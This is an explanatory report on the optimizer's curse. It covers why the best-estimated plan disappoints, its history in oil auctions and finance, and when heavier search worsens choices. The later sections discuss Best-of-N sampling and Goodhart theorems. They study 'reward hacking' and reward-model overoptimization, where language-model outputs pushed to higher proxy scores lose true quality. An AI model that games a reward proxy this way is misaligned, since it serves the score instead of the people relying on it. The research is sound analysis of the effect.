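# The optimizer's curse: why the best-looking plan disappoints, and whether stronger search makes it worse

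## What is the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is a result in decision analysis, the discipline that helps people choose among options by putting a number on each. If someone estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the one with the highest estimate, its actual value will on average be lower than that estimate. This happens even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The effect comes from selecting the highest estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both contribute.

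Smith and Winkler's smallest example has three options, all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one separately. The estimates are unbiased, so if the analyst repeated the study many times, the estimates of any one option would average zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, so roughly one in three is off by more than 1 in either direction. The analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option is worth zero, so the client should expect a shortfall of 0.85.

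Each estimate is as likely to land above zero as below it, and all three land below zero only one time in eight. The other seven times, the largest estimate is too high.

In the rest of this report, each of the three options is called a candidate plan, and whoever chooses among them (a board, a firm, a computer program) is the planner. A plan's true value, θ, is the average outcome it would have if someone carried it out many times in the real world, which is 0 for all three plans here. The estimate, V, is the value that the planner's model assigns to the plan. The model error is V minus θ, so a plan with an estimate of 1.2 has a favorable model error of 1.2 in this example. Expected disappointment is the average model error of the chosen plan, which is 0.85 here. Regret is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the chosen one. It is always zero in this example because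 the three plans are equally good.

Disappointment measures a plan against its own forecast, while regret measures it against the best plan on the list. With three worthless plans, the forecast for the chosen plan is far too high, but the choice is faultless because no other plan was better. The two terms are easy to confuse, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses "regret" for what this report calls disappointment. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he writes that a naive estimate of what the decision will bring is too optimistic, but that this does not mean the optimizer decides badly.

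Smith and Winkler think of the "true value" as the number that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while finding the true value could cost millions.

### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

The result does not depend on normal distributions, on there being three plans, or on the plans being equal. Hold the true values fixed. Let b be the plan with the highest true value and c the plan with the highest estimate. The identity of b is settled, whatever the analyst finds. The identity of c varies with the errors. Then:

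average of V(c) ≥ average of V(b) = θ(b) ≥ average of θ(c)

The first step holds because c has the highest estimate by definition, so V(c) is at least V(b) in every repetition and therefore on average. The equality follows from applying the no-bias assumption to plan b. The last step holds because no plan is worth more than the best one. Together, these steps show that the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of the winning plan. Ben-Haim's notes give much the same proof.

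According to *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022), the shortfall is strictly greater than zero whenever the planner has some chance of picking a plan other than the best. Almost any real decision meets that condition. There is no shortfall when the planner has only one candidate, since there is nothing to select.

One commenter under Gelman's post had long been confused because the result seemed to violate a basic rule about averages, and then saw that the chosen option is itself random. An estimate is unbiased for a plan named in advance. Over all repetitions of the study, the errors in the estimate of plan 2 average zero, but people act on that estimate only when plan 2 comes out on top, and over those repetitions the errors don't average zero.

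The same inequalities also imply that, with unbiased estimates, the expected disappointment is at least as large as the expected regret. The disappointment, V(c) − θ(c), is the sum of two differences. The first is the winning estimate minus the true value of the best plan, which is never negative on average. The second is the true value of the best plan minus that of the chosen plan, which is the regret. A planner can be heavily disappointed even when the regret is zero, as in the example.

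### When the plans really differ

Three plans with equal true values are close to the worst case, since even perfect estimates would be the same for all three. Smith and Winkler therefore set the true values to −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the errors unchanged. The further apart the true values are, the less often an error ranks the wrong plan first, and the smaller the expected disappointment.

The figures first published for this case were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them in a one-page note, *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”*, which is the source of the second and third columns in the table below. The regret column is calculated directly from the same assumptions.

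| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best plan | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

(Direct calculation gives 0.06 for the disappointment in the bottom row; the authors worked by simulation.)

At a separation of 1, neighboring plans differ by one standard deviation of the error. The planner then finds the best plan almost three-quarters of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. The curse fades only when the differences between plans are large compared with the errors. Regret, by contrast, starts at zero, because a wrong choice among equal plans loses nothing. It rises while the planner can still make mistakes that lose value, then falls once the best plan stands out enough that the planner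 seldom misses it.

The 2006 paper originally gave the disappointment as 0.22 at a separation of 1, 0.05 at 2 and 0.00 at 3, which made the curse look much milder than it is. Smith and Winkler attribute this to an error in their simulation model but do not describe the error. Subtracting the regret from the corrected disappointment gives 0.22 at a separation of 1, and the other rows match the old figures to about a hundredth. So the simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the true value of the best plan instead of the plan actually chosen. If so, even the two people who named the curse confused these two plans, and the distinction between them is what makes the curse hard to think about. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures without the correction.

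All this assumes that the errors on different plans are independent, but often they are not. Several ways of developing one oil field will share one estimate of how much oil is in the ground, and if that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good plans, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one plan is overestimated three times in four, and the chosen plan is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors always match, the chosen plan is as likely to be underestimated as overestimated, so the expected disappointment is zero. An error common to all the plans shifts every estimate equally and gives no plan an edge. If the errors always point in opposite directions, one plan is always overestimated, and the planner always picks it.

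### Where the idea came from

Oil companies ran into this problem before anyone had written about it. In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining won almost everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Management asked the research department for a remedy, according to Ed Capen, who worked there and later spoke to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. In 1971 Capen and his colleagues Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell published their analysis and called the problem the winner's curse.

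The economist Richard Thaler explains their reasoning in a column (Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*). Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. Such wide variation occurred at the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler says the winner can suffer in two ways. It may bid more than the tract is worth and lose money, or the tract may be worth less than its expert estimated, so that the company is disappointed even if it makes a profit.

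The milder of these has the same mathematical structure as the optimizer's curse. In an auction, many bidders estimate the value of one object and competition between them selects the winner, whereas in the optimizer's curse a single planner estimates the values of many objects and chooses among them.

By 1974, Keith Brown had applied the idea to investment decisions within a firm. He pointed out that if a company considers many projects and adopts a few, the adopted ones will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased across the full set. Ten years later, J. Richard Harrison and James March studied the gap between what decision makers expect and what they get, which they called "postdecision surprise". They found that the surprise is systematically unpleasant when uncertainty is great or there are many options. Meanwhile, corporate finance researchers built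 on Brown's note, and Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, connected it to regression to the mean. A project that measures far above average has probably benefited from a favorable error, so a second, independent measurement would most likely be lower.

In 2006, Smith and Winkler stated the result for decision analysis in general, showed that the disappointment can be substantial, and proposed a Bayesian correction. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached much the same conclusions for decision trees with many two-way choices, and published them a year later in "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". By Gelman's count, other papers have cited it three times since. Petroleum engineers, finance scholars, organization theorists and statisticians have each found some form of this effect, which suggests that it is not intuitive to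 people who make estimates for a living.

### What the curse is not

Forecasts of adopted projects would look overstated even if the forecasters were competent and honest, but a planner who keeps getting less than the forecasts promised will usually suspect the forecasters. Rasmusen reports a 1987 survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 companies, by Stephen Pruitt and Lawrence Gitman, in which 80 percent thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Of the respondents, 37 percent thought the overstatement was intentional and 36 percent blamed inexperience. Both explanations can be true, since project promoters gain from promising too much and people become too attached to their own plans.

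Wishful thinking and deliberate inflation push estimates up before anyone chooses a plan. A planner who picked a plan at random would still suffer from both, but not from the optimizer's curse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö call the shortfall from inflated estimates systematic bias and the shortfall from choosing the highest estimate selection bias, and they show how the two add up in a simple case. Four plans are each worth zero, the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and an optimistic forecaster adds 0.5 to every estimate. The expected disappointment is then 1.53, of which 0.5 comes from the forecaster's optimism and 1.03 from selection. Training or penalties that eliminated the optimism would still leave about two thirds of the disappointment.

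In principle, the rejected plans could show whether wishful forecasting or the optimizer's curse caused the disappointment. A wishful forecaster tends to overrate the rejected plans too, whereas the curse alone leaves them underrated on average. In the example with three plans, the errors average zero, so if the chosen plan looks 0.85 too good, the other two look about 0.42 too bad on average. In practice, nobody carries out the rejected plans, so their true values stay unknown. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö warn that analysts who apply standard regression methods only to the plans that went ahead will probably attribute too much of the shortfall to systematic bias and too little to selection.

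Bad luck is different from the optimizer's curse. A sound plan can turn out poorly, which is why the definition of true value averages over many outcomes. Smith and Winkler treat the result a planner actually sees as a random draw around the chosen plan's true value. This luck comes after the decision and can be good or bad, so it averages out over many decisions. The curse is already in the winning estimate when the planner chooses, and it does not average out over more decisions of the same kind. A single failed project is therefore weak evidence for the curse, or for anything else about how the planner chooses.

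## Does searching more plans make the outcome worse, or only the forecast?

According to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three equally good plans and by 1.54 with ten. Searching more plans therefore makes the forecast worse, but in this example it can't affect the outcome because every plan is worth the same. It can affect the outcome only if the plans differ and the estimates carry some information about which are better.

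### The normal model

In the standard model, n candidate plans have true values that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, so τ measures how much the plans really differ. Each estimate is the true value plus a model error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The true values and errors are all independent. The derivation also uses m(n), the average of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For three draws it is 0.85, the figure from the example with three worthless plans.

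Since an estimate is the sum of two independent parts, its variance is τ² + σ². The largest of the n estimates therefore averages √(τ² + σ²) · m(n).

To find out how much of this is real, take a single plan with estimate V. When two quantities are jointly normal, the average of one rises in a straight line with the other, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of true value and estimate is τ², so a plan with estimate V is worth V · τ²/(τ² + σ²) on average. This also holds for the plan that comes out on top, because the estimates of the other plans carry no information about its true value. Multiplying the average winning estimate by this fraction gives the true value, and the remainder is the disappointment:

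- average estimate of the chosen plan: √(τ² + σ²) · m(n)
- average true value of the chosen plan: τ²/√(τ² + σ²) · m(n)
- expected disappointment: σ²/√(τ² + σ²) · m(n)

If the plans are worth μ on average instead of zero, both the estimate and the true value go up by μ, and the disappointment stays the same.

The table gives the results when the plans differ as much as the errors do, with τ and σ both equal to 1.

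| Number of plans | Estimate of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan | Expected disappointment | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Going from ten plans to a million roughly triples both the disappointment and the true value of the chosen plan. In every row, half of the winning estimate is true value and half is error, because true values and errors have equal spreads. In general, the true-value share is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the spread of true values and σ is the spread of errors, so it does not depend on the number of plans, n.

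Regret, the gap in value between the best plan and the chosen one, also rises, from 0.45 with ten plans to 1.42 with a million. The chosen plan is worth 71 percent of the best one on average, however many plans there are, so the gap widens as both improve. The planner also becomes less likely to pick the best plan. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page on the statistics of extremes, explains that for any two imperfectly correlated measures, the chance that one candidate leads on both falls toward zero as the number of candidates grows. A planner with a million candidates will almost never pick the best one, but the plan it picks is still, on average, three times as good as one picked from ten.

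Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the researchers scored every version on 600 questions not used in the search. They picked a winner on a small part of those questions and measured it on the rest. The normal model estimated the share of the winner's lead over the average version that would survive, with an average error of about 6 percentage points. Replacing the normal distribution with the distribution of true effects in their data cut the error to about 3 points. When they picked the winner on 16 questions, only between 1 and 51 percent of its lead was real, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang took the inputs for the formulas from the same data, so the results are evidence that the model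 describes selection well, but they don't show that someone could have predicted the shortfall in advance.

### Why m(n) grows so slowly

The three formulas depend on n only through m(n), which has no simple exact formula but stays below √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. m(n) grows slowly because large values are so rare under a normal distribution. The share of draws above a high value x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). For about one of n draws to land above x, x²/2 has to be about ln n, which puts x near √(2 ln n). Each further increase of the same size therefore takes many more plans than the one before. Going from 10 plans to 1,000 adds 1.70 to m(n), but adding another 1.62 takes a further thousandfold increase. For ten billion draws, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.45.

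The upper limit also has a short proof, based on a standard method that appears in Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*. Let M be the largest of the n draws and s any positive number. Then:

e^(s·m(n)) ≤ average of e^(sM) ≤ n · e^(s²/2)

The left-hand inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The right-hand inequality holds because e^(sM) is one of the n positive terms e^(sX), so it can't exceed their sum, and each term averages e^(s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives m(n) ≤ (ln n)/s + s/2. The right side is smallest at s = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

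The limit is a poor approximation for short lists. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03. Even for a million candidates it is about 8 percent too high. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the much better approximation (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works for any n from two to 100 million and agrees with the table to within 0.01.

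The limit is still useful because it holds whatever the true values are and however the errors are correlated. The chosen plan's error can't be larger than the largest error on the list, so expected disappointment is at most σ√(2 ln n). *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which is about automated improvement of the software around a language model, applies this limit to its own scores. With 10 to about 30 candidates and one test run for each, selection could account for up to 0.05 or 0.06 of the winner's score, more than the paper's threshold of 0.035. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the error and therefore the limit. A planner with 10,000 candidates would have to cut the list to 10 to get the same reduction.

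### When a longer search improves the choice

The normal model is one case of a more general rule. The rule assumes that the candidates all come from the same source, with independent true values and errors, and that a plan with a higher estimate has a higher true value on average. Under these assumptions, more search improves the choice on average, or at worst leaves it as good as before. This is because an extra candidate either leaves the choice unchanged or replaces the chosen plan with one that has a higher estimate, and therefore a true value at least as high on average.

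This argument holds even when the errors are large. If σ = 3 and τ = 1, nine tenths of the winning estimate is error. Increasing the number of candidates from ten to a million then raises the planner's expected disappointment from 4.4 to 13.8, which would make its forecasts almost worthless, but the true value of its choice still rises from 0.49 to 1.54. The condition can fail for other reasons, for instance when the estimates of some plans are much noisier than those of others.

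The gain from a longer search can also be too small to notice. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions for a language model and keeps the version that scores highest on a fixed set of questions. With only 16 questions in that set, GEPA's own score showed an improvement of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task after 1,000 test calls. The real improvement, measured on 600 other questions, was 19.2 points. After 2,250 calls, the real improvement was 18.5 points, and GEPA's overstatement had grown from 19.6 to 26.5 points. These are averages over five runs, so the slight fall in the real improvement is not evidence that the longer search did harm.

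The formulas give much the same pattern when τ is small, because almost all the growth in the winning estimate is then disappointment. But they fit GEPA only loosely, because it builds new candidates from earlier ones and reuses the same questions throughout. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the normal model predicted.

A poor forecast can do damage even when the choice is sound. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on picking the best treatment in a randomized experiment, notes that practitioners need an accurate estimate of the winner's effect to justify using it and to set expectations. Similarly, a firm may pick the best of a thousand projects and still borrow too much against it because the forecast was too high.

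### Choices inside a plan

So far the planner has made one choice from one list. Many plans require several choices in sequence, and the planner picks the option with the highest estimate each time. A construction plan might involve choosing a site, then a design, then a contractor.

In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (2005 manuscript, published in 2007), Rogard, Gelman and Lu consider two methods of teaching mathematics, where the better method varies by school district. Officials want to use the better method in each district and to know what the national average score would be if every district did so. This is a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in which an analyst averages over the chance events and takes the best option at each choice. An average of unbiased estimates is itself unbiased, but taking the maximum introduces an upward bias. The maximum is a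 convex function, so errors in the scores raise it more often or by more than they lower it.

Gelman says in *The optimizer's curse* that the officials would go wrong only if they averaged the winning estimates over all the districts and used the result as a national forecast.

Averaging over many districts does not remove the upward bias. Suppose the two methods are equally good everywhere and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate in a district is then too high by 0.56 on average, and so is the national forecast. With a thousand districts, the random errors largely cancel out and the forecast's standard deviation is only about 0.03, so the officials would have a very precise figure that is too high by about twenty times its standard deviation.

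Rogard and his colleagues show that the bias depends on the size of the errors relative to the difference between the methods. If one method is better by one standard deviation of the error, the winning estimate exceeds that method's true value by 0.20 standard deviations on average. This is the bias they study, and it compares the forecast with the outcome if every district chose the better method. Some districts will choose the worse one, which lowers the average outcome by 0.24. The expected disappointment is therefore 0.44, more than twice the bias.

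When a plan's payoff is the sum of the payoffs at each stage, the overstatements add up too. Consider a plan with 20 stages. At each stage the planner chooses among three equally good options, each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and the choice doesn't affect other stages. The chosen estimate at each stage is too high by 0.85 on average, so the forecast for the plan is too high by about 17. If the planner had fixed all 20 options in advance, the error in the total would have averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 4.5. For the plan the planner actually picks, the error averages 17, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The winning estimate for a single stage is too low one time in eight, but the total for 20 stages is practically never too low.

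Adding stages inflates the forecast much faster than adding options. Doubling the number of stages would double the overstatement to 34, while doubling the number of options at each stage would raise it only to 25. If the planner put the same 60 estimates in a single list and chose one option from it, the winning estimate would be too high by 2.3.

The 20 stages allow about 3.5 billion complete plans. If each plan had its own independent error with a standard deviation of 4.5, the best-looking one would be overestimated by about 28, not 17. The overestimate is smaller here because the plans share errors. Two plans that differ only at stage 7 have the same errors at the other 19 stages, so there are far fewer separate chances for a large favorable error than the number of plans suggests. In many real decisions, an early choice determines which options are available later, so plans that diverge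 early have less in common. If every option on every branch has its own error, the overestimate is between 17 and 28.

### Errors that the plans share

Overlapping plans are one example of correlated errors. In the simplest case, each plan's model error is the sum of a common error, shared by every plan, and a specific error, unique to that plan. If a developer compares a thousand apartment block designs using one forecast of future rents, a mistake in the forecast is a common error as long as it affects every design by the same amount, while a mistake in the cost of one design's foundations is a specific error.

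An error common to all plans doesn't change their ranking, so the formulas for the chosen plan's true value and for the disappointment that selection causes still apply if σ stands for the plan-specific error only. The common error shifts the forecast by its full amount, however many plans the planner compares.

Suppose again that τ = 1 and that the total error has a variance of 1, but that half of this variance now comes from error shared by all the plans. With 1,000 candidates, the true value of the chosen plan rises from 2.29 to 2.65, and the expected disappointment falls from 2.29 to 1.32. Each estimate is no more accurate than before, but comparisons between plans are more accurate because the shared error cancels out. An even split is plausible. In Hu and Tang's experiments, where candidates faced the same questions and the same existing instruction, between 44 and 60 percent of the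 error variance was specific to a single candidate.

These averages assume that the common error has a mean of zero over many decisions. Its standard deviation here is 0.71, so in any one decision it may well be larger than the effect of selection. Comparing the designs with each other can't reveal an error in the developer's rent forecast, however many designs there are.

Hu and Tang ran into the same limit when they tried to correct their systems' reported progress. They scaled down each winner's lead using the scores of the competing candidates. Over 151 runs with 16 questions, this removed most of the average overstatement, but in individual settings the corrected figures were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points. The candidates shared the remaining error, so comparing their scores could not reveal it.

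An error common to all the designs can still lead to a bad decision if another option does not share it. The developer could instead put the money in government bonds, whose return does not depend on the rent forecast. An error in that forecast would not change which design looks best, but it could make that design look better than the bonds when it is worse.

Because errors can overlap to any degree, the number of candidates is often a poor guide to how much disappointment to expect. An investor who can put any fraction of a portfolio into each of 40 assets has infinitely many portfolios to choose from, which would make √(2 ln n) infinite. The actual overstatement is finite because portfolios with nearly the same weights have nearly the same error. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, study planners who use the same past data to choose a decision and to judge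 it. They show that this judgment is too optimistic on average and that, under their assumptions, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of observations. With twice as much data, the investor should expect about half the overstatement, even though the choice of portfolios is the same.

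## When does more search lead to a worse choice?

A longer search improves the choice as long as plans with higher estimates are worth more on average. This can stop being true near the top of a long list when the planner estimates some kinds of plan much less accurately than others, because the highest estimates then mostly belong to the least accurately estimated plans. It can also stop being true when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

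### When some plans are harder to estimate

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a small example in which a planner estimates some plans more accurately than others. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the example, the plans' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner knows the exact value of every plan worth more than 1 or less than −1. Its estimates of the plans in between are unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2.

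About 37 percent of the plans have an estimate above 1, and direct calculation shows that they are worth 0.74 on average. Only about 3 percent have an estimate above 3.5, and those are worth 0.31 on average. The planner estimates outstanding plans perfectly, but only about one plan in 4,300 is truly worth more than 3.5. Middling plans with a large favorable error are much more common and make up more than 99 percent of this top group, so the planner almost never picks an outstanding plan.

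As the planner demands ever higher estimates, the average true value falls to about 0.31 and then climbs toward 1. It climbs because a middling plan worth nearly 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach a very high estimate than one worth 0. Kwa and colleagues state that the average falls to zero, which appears to be a mistake. Their point still holds, because the average never exceeds 1 however hard the planner selects.

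*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organizational researcher James March that shows the same effect in competition between firms. Each firm's performance comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the mean matters less, and the top performer is probably the firm with the highest variance.

In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) model performance as depending on merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself, as when a popular song attracts listeners because it is popular. In their model, merit varies less between performers than the strength of this reinforcement does, so the very best results come mainly from performers whose early luck was strongly reinforced. The "second best" performers, whose results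 are high but not extreme, have the highest average merit.

Liu and Tsay illustrate this with a study of 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted next single. Ordinary regression to the mean would have brought the top acts closer to the rest, but not behind them. A next single's chart position is only a rough measure of talent, though, and luck affects it too.

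### Right answers against wrong answers

In Best-of-N, a program has a language model generate N answers to the same question and keeps the one that scores highest on a reward model, a model trained to rate answers. The answers are the candidate plans and the scores are the estimates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this method for problems with definite right and wrong answers. The program succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one, so the paper treats the selection as a race between them.

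With few answers, the outcome depends on typical scores. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and q the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With one answer, the program succeeds with probability p. With two, it succeeds if both are right, or if one is right and outscores the other, so the probability is p² + 2p(1 − p)q. The second answer therefore raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is more than one half.

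When there are many answers, the upper tails of the score distributions determine which group has the highest score. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of n again lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so as n grows, the top score eventually comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, even if that group's mean is lower. Combining the two effects gives four patterns.

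| Higher average score | Larger spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises steadily |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls steadily |

Yano and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for accuracy that rises and then falls. To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, they set the two approximate maxima equal:

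μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, with c for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Solving for n gives the turnover:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Suppose wrong answers score 1 lower on average than right ones, with a standard deviation 0.25 larger. The exponent is then 8, and the turnover comes near 3,000 candidates. If the standard deviation is 0.5 larger instead, the exponent is 2 and the turnover comes near 7. So a modest change in the spread of scores can determine whether searching a thousand candidates is sensible.

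The formula is a leading-order approximation, which keeps only the largest term in each maximum and ignores the shares of right and wrong answers. It also gives the point where the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one, and accuracy can start to fall well before that. In the paper's simulations, n* agreed well with the best number of candidates, but the two can be far apart. In the first example, half the answers are right and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at about 74 percent near 30 candidates. It falls to about 64 percent by 3,000 candidates and to 50 percent, no better than picking an answer at random, by roughly 50,000.

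Yano and colleagues also tested six real reward models on 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers had the higher average score in 89 percent of cases. In 71 percent of cases, right answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the larger spread. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy in those cases must eventually fall as the search considers more answers.

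Over all the problems together, however, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates for each of the four reward models with detailed results. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, it rose from 33.5 percent at 32 candidates to 39.5 percent at 8,192. On the problems classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same model rose from 15.7 percent to 16.2 percent at 256 candidates, then fell to 4.9 percent at 8,192. Because this group by definition includes only cases of reward hacking, the drop shows how severe the decline can be but is little evidence of how common it is.

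A late turnover probably explains much of the difference. The formula, applied to this reward model's average figures for answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gives a turnover of around 100 candidates on grade-school problems and thousands or more on harder competition problems. These figures are rough because the turnover varies between problems and the real scores are often not normally distributed. For several of the reward models, the scores passed a normality test less than half the time.

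### When the errors have heavy tails

The planner can also end up with a worse plan when it estimates every plan equally well. Suppose true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has an independent error from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, in which doubling the size of a large error makes it only about eight times rarer. Direct calculation gives these averages:

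| Number of plans | True value of the chosen plan | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 4.86 |

The chosen plan is best when the search covers around 20 candidates. With a million, the winning estimate averages about 140, but the chosen plan is worth almost exactly as much as one picked at random.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. It concerns a planner that accepts any plan with an estimate V of at least t, and it makes four assumptions:

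- The error is independent of the true value θ.
- The true values have a finite average.
- The errors are subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. For very large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does. In other words, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error.
- Very high true values are much rarer than equally large errors. For some p greater than 1, t^p · P(θ > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows.

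Then, as t rises without limit, the average true value of the accepted plans approaches the average over all plans. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the appendix to the earlier blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), contains a version of the same result. The post uses "catastrophic" to mean that the planner does as badly as if it had not selected at all. The word does not imply that the chosen plan is harmful.

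This happens because a heavy tail is almost flat far from the center. To reach an estimate of 100, a plan worth 0 needs an error of 100, while a plan worth 3 needs an error of 97. If the frequency of errors above a given size falls with the cube of that size, the plan worth 3 is only about 10 percent more likely to reach 100. Plans worth 3 or more are about one in 740, so with such a small advantage the accepted group looks much like the full list. If errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a plan worth 3 is more than 100 billion times as likely as a plan worth 0 to reach an estimate of 10, because it needs an error of 7 rather than 10.

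Kwa and colleagues prove a matching result for light tails. If the error is independent of the true value, its tail falls off as fast as a normal distribution's, and true values have no upper limit, then the average true value of the accepted plans grows without limit as t rises. Heavy-tailed true values can also help the planner. If the errors have much lighter tails, the first theorem applies with true value and error swapped, and almost all of an extreme estimate is true value. A venture investor whose best companies are worth thousands of times the typical one may be in this position, if the valuation errors don't have equally heavy tails.

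More selection can lead to a worse choice when errors last and are heavy-tailed. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term that it kept for life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10 percent. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With heavy-tailed luck, it rose at first and then fell back toward 50 percent, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

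When the researchers redrew each firm's luck every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with heavy tails, because each period was a new test that a firm could pass without an extreme result. By contrast, a planner's model error usually persists, since running the same model on the same plan again tends to give much the same estimate.

### How realistic are the theorem's assumptions?

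Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, using scores for 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although one set of scores for random text was ambiguous. They also used a program to search for strings with unusually high scores and found nothing extreme. These results are limited evidence for light tails, because the researchers could measure only total scores, not the error separately from the true value, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

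Independence is harder to defend. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges that real reward models seem to violate it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* says the assumption was chosen partly to show that selection can fail even when nothing links the error to the true value. Weaker assumptions that look sufficient often are not. In the example with the middling plans, the errors are normal and every estimate is unbiased, but the average true value stays below 1 because the size of the error depends on the true value.

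Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true value are probably uncommon, and dependence is the more likely source of trouble. Sampling error in an experiment can be close to independent of the true effect, but it tends to be nearly normal because the estimate averages over many people. Errors large enough to produce heavy tails more often come from flaws in the planner's model, and the features that trigger a flaw usually affect the true value as well. For example, if a model of construction costs ignores fire risk, leaving out a staircase raises a design's estimated value and lowers its true value. A planner that searches harder for such savings can end up with something worse than a random design, which can't happen in the limit that the theorem describes.

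In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton pushed language models toward answers with increasingly high reward-model scores. Past a point, the true quality of the answers began to fall, a pattern they called overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues note that this should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because answers that the reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. They also say the 2022 reward models may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

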